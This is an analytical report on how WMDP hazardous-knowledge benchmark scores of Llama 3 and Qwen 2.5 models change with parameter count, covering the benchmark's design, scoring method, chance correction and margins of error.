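# Hazardous-knowledge scores of small open language models, by parameter count

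## What WMDP asks and how to read a score

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers use it as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the questions and an unlearning method, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. At the time, AI companies and government institutes kept most of their tests for hazardous knowledge private, and those tests covered only a few routes to misuse. Because WMDP is public, anyone can test any model on the same questions, including small models that run on a single desktop computer.

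A language model's size is its number of parameters. The model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The parameters are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts until the predictions become good. In this report, a small model has about 1 to 10 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. In the common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

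Many small models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Examples include models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma families. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts, or apply unlearning just before it offers the model to customers. Once a company has released the parameters, it can do none of this, and anyone who has downloaded them can train the model further on any text. The knowledge an open-weight model contains at release therefore matters more than it would for a model available only through a company's own interface.

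A WMDP score is hard to interpret alone, because a model that answers more questions of every kind correctly will probably do better on WMDP too. It is usually reported with a score on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a four-choice test of general knowledge that Dan Hendrycks, later a senior author of the WMDP paper, published with colleagues in 2020. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, economics, physics and college biology. It partly overlaps with WMDP because it also covers virology and computer security.

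### Writing and filtering the questions

*The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners that the center convened with the data company Scale AI. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop. For each of the three fields, the writers began with a threat model, which sets out the stages an attacker would have to pass through and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions that an attacker might face at those stages. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

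The biology threat model follows the biotechnology cycle of having an idea, designing an agent, building it, testing it, learning from the result and trying again. Most of the biology questions concern agents that spread from person to person, because Li and colleagues expect most of the new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make such agents easier to obtain or modify. The cybersecurity threat model has four stages: reconnaissance, finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, the attack itself, and keeping control of a machine afterwards. Li and colleagues emphasized finding weaknesses, which is often the hardest part of an attack and can take skilled people years. They judged that language models might speed it up because the models handle large amounts of unstructured data well. The chemistry questions run from sourcing materials to deploying a weapon.

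A public test of dangerous knowledge could itself spread that knowledge, and the writers' answer to this problem determines what a score can mean. They sorted knowledge into three levels. General knowledge, such as what ransomware is, sits at the bottom, and directly usable instructions sit at the top. WMDP draws on the level between. Its questions cover precursors, neighbors or components of the dangerous material:

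- A precursor comes earlier on the same path. Published research on enhancing pathogens, for example, precedes the development of new ones.
- A neighbor lies close to the sensitive material without crossing into it. Li and colleagues took this approach in chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very hazardous.
- A component is one part of a larger whole. A cyberweapon needs several working parts, and a question can cover one of them.

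The writers also favored questions about offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge because they intended the test as a target for unlearning, and a model that lost its knowledge of laboratory safety would be worse for everyone.

Next, experts in each field flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped them all. Because biology and chemistry raised the most concern, two additional experts reviewed each question in those fields. Outside lawyers then assessed the set against U.S. export controls. The set also omits some topics entirely. Li and colleagues write that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses). They also added nothing on the release of pandemic agents beyond what their questions on historical weapons programs already covered, so WMDP has the least coverage of the most dangerous knowledge.

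### Subject areas and releases

The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers the history of biological weapons and bioterrorism, published research on enhanced pathogens, the viral vectors used in gene therapy, the laboratory reconstruction of viruses, controls on access to biological materials, and methods of measuring what a virus does. WMDP-Cyber covers the four stages of an attack, and its questions also differ in kind. Of its 1,987 questions, 881 (44%) require the model to read assembly code (low-level processor instructions), source code or captured network traffic and work out what it does or contains. The model can't answer many of these from recall alone. A low WMDP-Cyber score may therefore reflect weak code reading as much as missing facts about attacks, so the two parts need separate scores.

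Two versions of WMDP are in use under the same name. The first, released in March 2024, had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement. The version that Li and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning has 3,668.

| Part | First release, March 2024 | Release since April 23, 2024 | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
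| WMDP-Bio | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| WMDP-Chem | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

The project's notes, which are copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, explain the changes. On March 8, 2024, the team fixed a fault in how WMDP-Cyber shuffled its answer choices. On April 23, it fixed formatting errors across the test and removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It replaced the files at every download location at the same time, so a study that downloaded the questions after that date should have the smaller set. Few papers state which release they used, and the number of questions is often the only clue.

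Scores on the two releases are not strictly comparable. Between the earlier and later results that Li and colleagues published, Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 63.7% on the biology questions, and Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model from 01.AI, fell from 76.3% to 75.3%. On cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B rose from 42.9% to 44.0% and Yi-34B from 45.8% to 49.7%. Biology scores may have fallen because the discarded questions were closer to general knowledge and so easier, and cybersecurity scores may have risen because very long questions are hard for models to answer, but nobody appears to have tested either explanation. Both models' MMLU scores also fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the scoring set-up probably accounts for a little of the movement. A shift of 3.9 points, like Yi-34B's on cybersecurity, is enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

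### From question to score

Most published WMDP scores come from likelihood scoring, in which the model never writes an answer. Suppose a baking test includes the question "Which tool flattens dough?" with four options: A, a whisk; B, a rolling pin; C, a sieve; D, a ladle.

1. A program assembles the prompt. It begins with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then gives the question and the four lettered options, and ends with the word "Answer" and a colon. It includes no worked examples, a format that researchers call zero-shot.
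2. The model processes the prompt once and assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next. Say that it gives 45% to "I", 30% to "B", 10% to "A", 4% to "C" and 2% to "D", and spreads the remaining 9% over everything else.
3. The program compares the four letters and discards the rest. B has the highest probability of the four, so B counts as the model's answer.
4. The program marks the answer right or wrong, moves to the next question, and at the end reports the percentage of right answers.

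In this example the most likely next word was "I", perhaps the beginning of "I can't help with that", and in conversation the model might well have refused. Likelihood scoring ignores the refusal and records which answer the model would give if forced to choose. This suits a study of knowledge because someone who has the model's parameters can often train it to stop refusing.

The method also has drawbacks. It gives a right answer the same credit whether the model assigned it a probability of 30% or 99%. The model also has to answer without working through the problem in writing, which probably matters little for factual questions and more for questions that require tracing a piece of code. Small differences in prompt wording can change scores too. Li and colleagues kept the wording constant by using a widely shared scoring program, the lm-evaluation-harness, and studies that use it are easier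 to compare with each other.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Someone who picks letters at random will get about a quarter of four-choice questions right. This chance level of 25% is the real zero of the scale, and a direct comparison of percentages hides it. In Li and colleagues' earlier results Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% on WMDP-Cyber and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 and the strongest they tested, scored 51.8%. Divide one by the other and the small model appears to reach 83% of the large one's performance. Guessing alone, though, would earn 25 points of each score, which is more than half of Zephyr-7B's and nearly half of GPT-4's. The above-chance share takes that part out:

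above-chance share = (small model's score − 25) ÷ (larger model's score − 25)

On WMDP-Cyber, Zephyr-7B scored 17.9 points above the 25% expected from guessing and GPT-4 scored 26.8 points above it, so Zephyr-7B's margin was 67% of GPT-4's. On WMDP-Bio, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% and GPT-4 81.6%, which gives margins of 40.5 and 56.6 points, or a ratio of 72%.

The formula assumes that a model has the answer to some fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (score − 25) ÷ 75 when the score is in percent. A score of 57% corresponds to a *k* of about 43%. Dividing one *k* by another cancels the 75 and gives the above-chance share. The assumption is crude, because a model without the right answer can still beat random guessing by ruling out one or two wrong options or by picking up hints from the way the options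 are worded. (Some WMDP questions are shortcut questions, which a model can answer from the wording alone.) In both cases the share overstates the model's knowledge.

To see how scores grow with size, the natural step is to count in multiples of the parameter count, since going from 1 to 2 billion parameters is a much bigger change than going from 100 to 101 billion. Points per tenfold expresses the gain on that scale:

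points per tenfold = (larger model's score − smaller model's score) ÷ log₁₀(larger parameter count ÷ smaller parameter count)

On the current release, Yi-34B scored 75.3% on WMDP-Bio and Zephyr-7B scored 63.7%, a gap of 11.6 points. Yi-34B has about 4.9 times as many parameters, and the base-10 logarithm of 4.9 is 0.69, so the score rises about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters. On WMDP-Cyber, where the models scored 49.7% and 44.0%, the rate is about 8 points. Different developers trained the two models on different data, so these rates mix the effect of size with the effects of other differences. Comparisons within one family isolate the effect of size better, because a single developer trains several sizes in much the same way. Even then, the rate assumes that scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in parameters, which cannot hold near 25% or 100%.

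Every score also carries sampling error, because the questions are only a sample of those that the writers could have asked. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, on *n* questions, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A score of 57% on the 1,273 biology questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 1,273), or about 2.7 points either way. The margin is about 2.2 points for a score of 44% on the larger cybersecurity set, and nearly 5 points on the 408 chemistry questions. By the same formula, a model that guesses on every biology question will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so a score of 27% on WMDP-Bio is no evidence of knowledge.

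If two models each score around 57% on WMDP-Bio, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3.8 points when their errors are independent. In practice it is somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Measures calculated from these scores have larger errors. Zephyr-7B's share of 72% in biology has a margin of about 5 points, and its 67% in cybersecurity has a margin of about 9, because GPT-4's lead over guessing was much narrower there. The 17 points per tenfold increase in the example above could plausibly be as low as 12 or as high as 22. These margins don't account for changes in release, prompt or scoring method.

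### What a score supports

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. But they say a model with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to combine separate facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

There are further reasons to be cautious about high scores. Picking the right option from four is easier than producing the answer unprompted. Li and colleagues also note that much of the knowledge in the building stage of their biology threat model is easy for a low-skilled person to find online. A high score on those questions shows that the model has absorbed public text, but shows little about how much the model would help someone who can already search the web.

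Another objection is that knowledge is the wrong thing to measure, since the hard part of making a biological weapon may be getting the materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen that constraint, that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around it, and that more knowledge of dangerous agents raises the expected harm even if other obstacles remain. The first two mechanisms are real, though the paper does not measure how large either effect is, and the third reply is closer to an assumption.

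The claim about low scores is the more useful of the two for small models, but it depends on two conditions. The test must draw out whatever knowledge the model has, which a single forced choice of letter may not do. Scores on the published questions must also track the dangerous knowledge that was left out of them. Li and colleagues could check this second condition directly because they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B on these questions before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, which was 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% after. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

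This small experiment shows that, for this model, the withheld questions were about as hard as the public ones, and that removing the public knowledge also removed the sensitive knowledge. It does not establish that models in general rank in the same order on both sets, which a comparison of many small models needs. One model in two states gives only two data points, and the second is so close to chance that almost any set of questions on the same subject would have produced a similar score. Adding one model of another size would have helped little, but a dozen models with scores spread between 30% and 80% would have been a real test. With only 122 questions, a score in the sixties also has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so there could be a sizable gap between scores described as "similar".

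Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured only accuracy on more multiple-choice questions. WMDP-Cyber lacks even this support, because all 122 withheld questions concern biology.

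## Llama 3 from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Meta's Llama 3 models give a cleaner test of how size affects scores than Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, because one company trained them all, at sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports WMDP scores for every size, all measured with the same program. On WMDP-Bio, scores rise from 57% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and more than half of that rise comes below 8 billion parameters. On WMDP-Cyber, they rise much more steadily, from 36% to 62%.

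### How FAR.AI ran the test

The four researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They released the paper in July 2025 as a preprint marked "work in progress", and FAR.AI later announced in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it would present the work as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They mainly studied what happens when someone removes the training that makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests, and found that the knowledge scores barely change. The scores below are for the models as Meta released them.

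All the models are instruction-tuned, meaning that Meta trained them further to follow requests and hold a conversation. They come from three releases:

- Llama 3.2 supplied the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.
- Llama 3.1 supplied those with 8, 70 and 405 billion.
- Llama 3.3 supplied a second model with 70 billion.

The two 70-billion-parameter models scored so similarly that the paper's plots include only Llama 3.3. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter summary on FAR.AI's website, plots Llama 3.1 instead, so the two sets of charts differ slightly at that size.

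The team used likelihood scoring, though they add that models rarely refuse WMDP questions, because the questions are mild. They ran the scoring with their own toolkit, so the prompts may differ from those in the lm-evaluation-harness that Li and colleagues used. That difference alone could explain a gap of a point or two between a Llama score here and a score from another paper.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe WMDP as having nearly 4,000 questions and cite the version in the 2024 conference proceedings, so they probably used the current, smaller release. The margins of error below assume they did. They estimated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random thousands of times to see how far the average moves, but they show these intervals only in bar charts. The margins here therefore come from the standard formula for sampling error.

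### Scores by size

The table gives the scores of the unmodified models and their above-chance shares, with the 405-billion model as the larger model in the formula.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Above-chance share, biology | Above-chance share, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 57% | 36% | 53% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 66% | 40% | 68% | 41% |
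| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 73% | 46% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 83% | 56% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 82% | 57% | 95% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 85% | 62% | 100% | 100% |

Dombrowski and colleagues put the 1-billion-parameter model's biology score at "around 55%" in their discussion but at 57% in their full results. All the calculations here use 57%.

Scores in both biology and cybersecurity rose with every increase in model size. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 12 points below the largest model in biology and 16 points below it in cybersecurity. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 28 and 26 points. Even that model did better than guessing in cybersecurity, where it scored 36%, 11 points above chance, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

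The cybersecurity questions were also harder for these models than the biology questions. The 70-billion models scored 56% and 57% in cybersecurity, about what the 1-billion model scored in biology. Because the questions are different, the similar scores don't show whether the models have equal knowledge of the two fields. The two sets of scores cover different parts of the scale, which affects how steep each one looks.

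### How quickly the scores rise

The biology score rises by 16 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, or about 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters (16 ÷ log₁₀ 8). It rises by 12 points between 8 and 405 billion parameters, an increase of about 51 times, or about 7 points per tenfold increase (12 ÷ log₁₀ 51).

The same calculation for cybersecurity gives a gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters below 8 billion (10 ÷ 0.90) and about 9 points above it (16 ÷ 1.70). Above 8 billion parameters, biology scores therefore rise at well under half their earlier rate, and cybersecurity scores at a little over four-fifths of theirs.

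Sampling error is too small to explain the change in biology, where the two rates differ by well over their margins of error of about 4 and 2 points. In cybersecurity, the margins are about 3 and 2 points, and a constant rate of 10 would fit both measurements.

Comparing each model size with the next shows where the biology scores level off. The table gives ranges where the result depends on which of the two 70-billion-parameter models is used.

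| Step (billions of parameters) | WMDP-Bio, points per tenfold | WMDP-Cyber, points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 3 to 8 | 16 | 14 |
| 8 to 70 | 10 to 11 | 11 to 12 |
| 70 to 405 | 3 to 4 | 7 to 8 |

The rates of gain for individual steps are noisy. The published scores are whole percentages, so the difference between two of them can be off by almost a point. Over a step as short as 3 to 8 billion parameters, that rounding moves the rate by about 2 points, and sampling error adds about 7 more. The apparent jump in the cybersecurity rate from 8 to 14 is within that noise. The fall in the biology rate is better supported because it continues through all four steps. The largest model's lead of 2 to 3 points in biology is no bigger than the margin of error on the difference, so the true gain from 70 to 405 billion parameters could be close to zero.

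A straight line from the smallest model's score to the largest's, with parameter count on a logarithmic scale, fits the cybersecurity scores better than the biology scores. In cybersecurity, the line predicts 41%, 45% and 54% for the models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the measured scores are 40%, 46% and 56 to 57%, all within 3 points of the line. In biology, the line predicts 62%, 67% and 77%, and the measured scores are 66%, 73% and 82 to 83%, which are 4 to 6 points higher. Biology scores rise with every increase in size, but the pace is far from consistent, although Dombrowski and colleagues describe the scores as showing "consistent scaling across parameter sizes".

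These calculations use the rounded sizes in the models' names. The model card that Meta publishes with *Llama 3.2 1B* gives the exact sizes of the two smallest models as 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters. Using 1.23 billion instead of 1 billion raises the rates below 8 billion parameters to about 20 points per tenfold increase in size in biology and 12 in cybersecurity. The pattern is the same, with slightly more flattening in both fields.

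The above-chance share measures the same gap at a single model size. In biology, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 32 points above chance, which is 53% of the largest model's 60. In cybersecurity, it scored 11 points above chance, or 30% of the largest model's 37. The 8-billion-parameter model's shares are 80% in biology and 57% in cybersecurity. All four shares have margins of error of roughly 5 to 7 points.

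These shares are measured against the 405-billion model and would be smaller against a stronger one. They would be lowest against a perfect score, at 43% in biology and 15% in cybersecurity for the 1-billion model, and 64% and 28% for the 8-billion model. The 8-billion model's biology share is therefore between 64% and 80% against any larger model that scores at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why biology levels off and cybersecurity barely does

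Dombrowski and colleagues report the scores without asking why the two fields differ, so what follows is interpretation.

The simplest explanation is that the largest models already answer most of the biology questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. Under the guessing assumption behind the above-chance share, a score of 85% means that the model has the answer to about 80% of the questions. A larger model could gain at most 15 points. In cybersecurity, the largest model has the answer to only about 49% of the questions, so there is much more room for improvement. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, supports this explanation by describing WMDP as largely saturated, meaning that leading models already score close to the maximum.

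One way to check the explanation is to replace percentages with a measure that has no upper limit. For each model, divide the fraction of questions it has the answer to by the fraction it lacks. In biology this ratio is 0.74 for the 1-billion model, 1.8 for the 8-billion model and 4.0 for the 405-billion model. In cybersecurity it is 0.17, 0.39 and 0.97. The growth in the ratio for each tenfold increase in parameters is then:

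| Range (billions of parameters) | WMDP-Bio, ratio multiplies by | WMDP-Cyber, ratio multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 to 405 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Measured this way, scores in the two fields follow almost the same pattern, with gains slowing as models grow. Most of the contrast between the flattening biology curve and the nearly straight cybersecurity curve seems to come from where the scores lie on the percentage scale. A given increase in the ratio adds the most points when a model knows about half the answers. The cybersecurity scores are still climbing toward that middle range, while the biology scores have already passed through it. The calculation relies on a crude model of guessing and three model sizes per field, and the slowdown in cybersecurity is only just larger than its margin of error. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that extra parameters keep adding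 cybersecurity knowledge at a steady rate while gains in biology knowledge shrink.

The ceiling also can't explain all the flattening in biology, because the slowdown remains after the change of measure. The questions the largest models still miss may depend on facts that rarely appear in training text, which would make each further gain harder. Some may have a wrong or ambiguous official answer, in which case the real maximum is below 100% and the models are closer to it than they appear. Nobody at FAR.AI checked the missed questions for either possibility.

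Another possible explanation is the type of question. Epoch AI writes that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion" and that many of its questions resemble a science quiz. A small model can learn widely repeated facts, so it might already do well on such questions, leaving larger models little room to improve. Cybersecurity is different because it has many code-reading questions, which Li and colleagues designed to measure how well a model reasons.

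This explanation probably accounts for part of why small models start so much lower in cybersecurity, but it explains the shape of the curves less well. Chemistry scores keep climbing much as cybersecurity scores do (40%, 46%, 53%, 65 to 67% and 73% over the same five sizes), even though Epoch AI's description covers the chemistry questions too. The ceiling explanation fits this better, since chemistry also starts low. Scoring the code-reading and recall questions separately at every size would be a direct test. If scores on the cybersecurity recall questions flattened as biology scores do while scores on the code questions kept rising, the kind of question would matter more than the calculation above suggests.

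Shortcut questions could also contribute. If they raise the small models' biology scores, the whole curve looks flatter than it should.

### Differences other than size

Parameter count is not the only thing that changes from one Llama model to the next, and the largest complication is at the bottom of the range. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the announcement of the release, the company did not train the 1- and 3-billion models from scratch. It made them from larger ones in two stages:

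1. Pruning. Meta started from Llama 3.1 8B, removed parts of the network and adjusted the remaining numbers, aiming for a smaller model that kept as much of the original's performance as possible.
2. Distillation. Meta then trained the smaller models using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. In ordinary training, a model sees only the word that actually came next in a text. In distillation, it also learns from the probabilities that a larger model assigned to all the words that could have come next, which carry more information about each example.

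Meta's stated reason is that a small model can perform better when trained with a larger model as its teacher than when trained from scratch. If so, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models probably score higher than they would have without that help, and the curve rises less steeply at the bottom than it would from size alone. For illustration, if the help added 5 points to the 1-billion model's biology score, scores below 8 billion parameters would rise by about 23 points per tenfold increase in parameters without it, instead of 18, and the later flattening would look even sharper. Meta published no WMDP score for a 1-billion model it had trained from scratch, so the size of the effect is unknown.

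The scores at the lower end of the table therefore partly measure how much knowledge survives when a developer shrinks a model. The 1-billion model has about 15% as many parameters as the 8-billion model that Meta cut it from, but 67% of the larger model's above-chance score in biology and 52% in cybersecurity. The 3-billion model has 40% of the parameters, with 85% of the above-chance score in biology and 71% in cybersecurity. This is useful to anyone concerned about what small open-weight models contain, since developers can now cheaply pass much of a larger model's knowledge down to one that runs on a phone.

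Limiting the comparison to Llama 3.1 excludes the pruned models and leaves three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their biology scores are 73%, 83% and 85%, and their cybersecurity scores are 46%, 56% and 62%. Biology scores rise by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 8 and 70 billion, but by only about 3 between 70 and 405 billion, so the flattening does not depend on the pruned models. In cybersecurity the rate drops from 11 to 8, which is within the margin of error. This comparison includes only one small model, so it can't show what happens between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

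The two 70-billion-parameter models give a rough idea of how much the release matters when size stays the same. Llama 3.3 scored 1 point lower than Llama 3.1 in biology and 1 point higher in cybersecurity. Both differences are well within sampling error, which supports using either model in the table. The comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of Llama 3.2, whose text models went through a different process from the start.

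The team almost certainly tested a compressed copy of the unmodified 405-billion model, which may have lowered its score. At two bytes per parameter, the full model takes up 810 gigabytes, and the team's eight graphics processors hold about 640 gigabytes between them. When they tested modified versions of the model, they used a copy compressed to one byte per parameter. Meta's model card reports that a much harsher compression, to half a byte per parameter for most of the model, lowered the MMLU score of the 1-billion model by up to 6 points and that of the 3-billion model by up to 3. The loss at one byte is probably much smaller, but any loss would make the top of both curves look slightly flatter than it is.

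The smallest models are less likely to have been trained on the questions. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for the main training data of the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, and the first version of WMDP appeared in March 2024. The training data may include the published papers and websites that the questions draw on, but WMDP is meant to detect knowledge from such sources.

Meta's safety documentation for these models assumes that less capable models carry less risk. The model card calls the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 70B and 405B would help an attacker with chemical and biological weapons, and it concluded that the results also covered the smaller models. It reasoned similarly about cyberattacks from tests of the 405-billion model. The WMDP scores are consistent with this reasoning, since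 both smaller models scored below every Llama 3.1 model on both parts. But whether a model helps an attacker also depends on how well it follows instructions and how readily it refuses.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that they studied only two model families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and would need to study more to show that their findings about safeguards hold generally. The rates above may not generalize either, because other developers choose different training text for their small models. A company that trained mostly on scientific papers or code could get quite different scores at the same parameter counts.

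The study also has no test of general knowledge to compare with the WMDP scores. Its only general measure is an AI judge's rating of each model's answers to 100 trivia questions, and the summary on FAR.AI's website describes that rating as independent of whether the answers are true. Meta's own MMLU scores for the three smallest models rise from 49.3% to 69.4% over the same range of sizes, so the WMDP gains could reflect a general increase in knowledge rather than anything specific to weapons or cyberattacks.

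## Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters

Llama 3 is one company's family, and Meta made its two smallest models by shrinking a larger one, so Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family is a useful second comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues scored five Qwen 2.5 chat models with the program they used for Llama, so differences between the families are unlikely to come from the scoring method. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (72 billion), biology scores rise from 51% to 84% and cybersecurity scores from 34% to 63%.

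Alibaba has since released newer Qwen models, but it documented the training of this generation fairly well. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the company's Qwen team trained the models on 18 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The team describes no pruning or distillation, but earlier Qwen models with 72 billion parameters wrote some of the training text on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

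### How fast each subject climbs

The table gives the scores of the unmodified models. The above-chance shares use the 72-billion model as the larger model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Above-chance share, biology | Above-chance share, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 51% | 34% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 67% | 41% | 71% | 42% |
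| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 75% | 53% | 85% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 32 | 81% | 61% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 | 84% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has about a tenth as many parameters as the 72-billion model and scores 9 points lower in biology and 10 points lower in cybersecurity. Even the 0.5-billion model scores above chance in both subjects, though only by 9 points in cybersecurity.

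The next table turns each step into points per tenfold. The 95% margins count sampling error only.

| Step (billions of parameters) | WMDP-Bio, points per tenfold | WMDP-Cyber, points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 34 ± 8 | 15 ± 6 |
| 1.5 to 7 | 12 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 |
| 7 to 32 | 9 ± 5 | 12 ± 5 |
| 32 to 72 | 9 ± 8 | 6 ± 9 |

Biology scores rise fastest below 1.5 billion parameters, at nearly three times the rate of the next step up in model size. The two rates differ by about 22 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the slowdown. Above 1.5 billion, the biology rates are too close together to rank.

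Cybersecurity scores climb fastest between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but this finding is much weaker. The rate of 18 is only 3 points above the rate before it and 6 above the rate after it, and the margins of error on those differences are 8 to 10 points. The peak also depends on using the percentage scale. The ratio of known to unknown answers, used earlier for Llama, grows fastest among the smallest models in cybersecurity too. It multiplies by about 4.2 per tenfold increase in parameters in the first step, then by 3.2, 1.9 and 1.4.

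The half-billion model's score is the least dependable of the five. Dombrowski and colleagues briefly retrained copies of each model to study refusals. After 4, 10 and 62 training steps on three different sets of conversations, this model's biology score was 45%, 54% and 55%, while the 1.5-billion model's stayed at 66% or 67%. That little training can't have taught or erased much biology, so the differences probably reflect how reliably a very small model can express what it knows as a letter answer. The Qwen team's own results suggest the same weakness. On MMLU-redux, a version of MMLU with corrected answers, the half-billion model scored 45.1% before chat training and 24.1% after. If 55% is the better starting value for biology, the first rate drops from 34 to 25, still about twice the second.

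### Qwen and Llama at the same size

For the three pairs of models that can be compared directly, the table shows Qwen's lead over Llama in percentage points, with the margin of error on the difference.

| Qwen model | Llama model | Lead in biology | Lead in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 ± 4 | 1 ± 3 |
| 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 ± 3 | 7 ± 3 |
| 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 |

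Only the cybersecurity leads of the two larger Qwen models exceed sampling error. The true margins of error are probably somewhat smaller, because both models in each comparison answer the same questions, but not small enough to make a 2-point lead in biology convincing. Replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 70B changes the leads in the last row to 1 and 7 points.

In the first row, Llama 3.2 3B has about twice as many parameters as its Qwen counterpart, so a tie there means that Qwen does better for its size. Drawing straight lines between the Qwen scores, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, gives estimates at Llama's exact sizes. At 1.23 billion parameters, Qwen would score about 64% in biology and 40% in cybersecurity, compared with 57% and 36% for Llama 3.2 1B. At 3.21 billion, it would score about 71% and 47%, compared with 66% and 40% for Llama 3.2 3B. These estimates have margins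 of error of roughly 3 points, plus any error from assuming a straight line.

Qwen's biology lead shrinks from about 7 points near 1 billion parameters to 5 near 3 billion and 1 or 2 from 7 billion up. Its cybersecurity lead grows from about 4 points to 7 and then stays there. Among the smallest models, the choice of developer affects scores about as much as doubling the parameter count.

Meta used pruning and distillation to shrink larger models into its two smallest Llama models. This may have raised their scores, but they did not outscore Qwen models of similar size made without these methods.

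### Does training on code explain the cybersecurity lead?

Code is the obvious candidate, since 44% of WMDP-Cyber questions involve reading code or captured network traffic. Alibaba put a great deal of code into Qwen 2.5, and the Qwen team reports that it mixed the training data for its specialist coding models into the data for its general ones. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the coding data, which include public GitHub repositories in 92 programming languages, records of changes that programmers made to their code, and synthetic programs that the team kept only if they ran. The data also include documentation, tutorials and blog posts about programming. The Qwen team doesn't give the share of code in the general models' training text.

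A 7-point lead is worth about 139 questions. If Qwen 7B earned its whole lead on the 881 code-reading questions and tied with Llama 8B on everything else, it would lead by about 16 points on those 881. A gap of that size is plausible, because in the Qwen team's tests its 7-billion-parameter chat model beat Llama 3.1 8B by 10 to 20 points on four tests of writing programs. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the scores were 84.8% and 72.6%. But writing Python is a different skill from tracing assembly code, and nobody has published the two models' scores on the code-reading questions alone, which would test the explanation.

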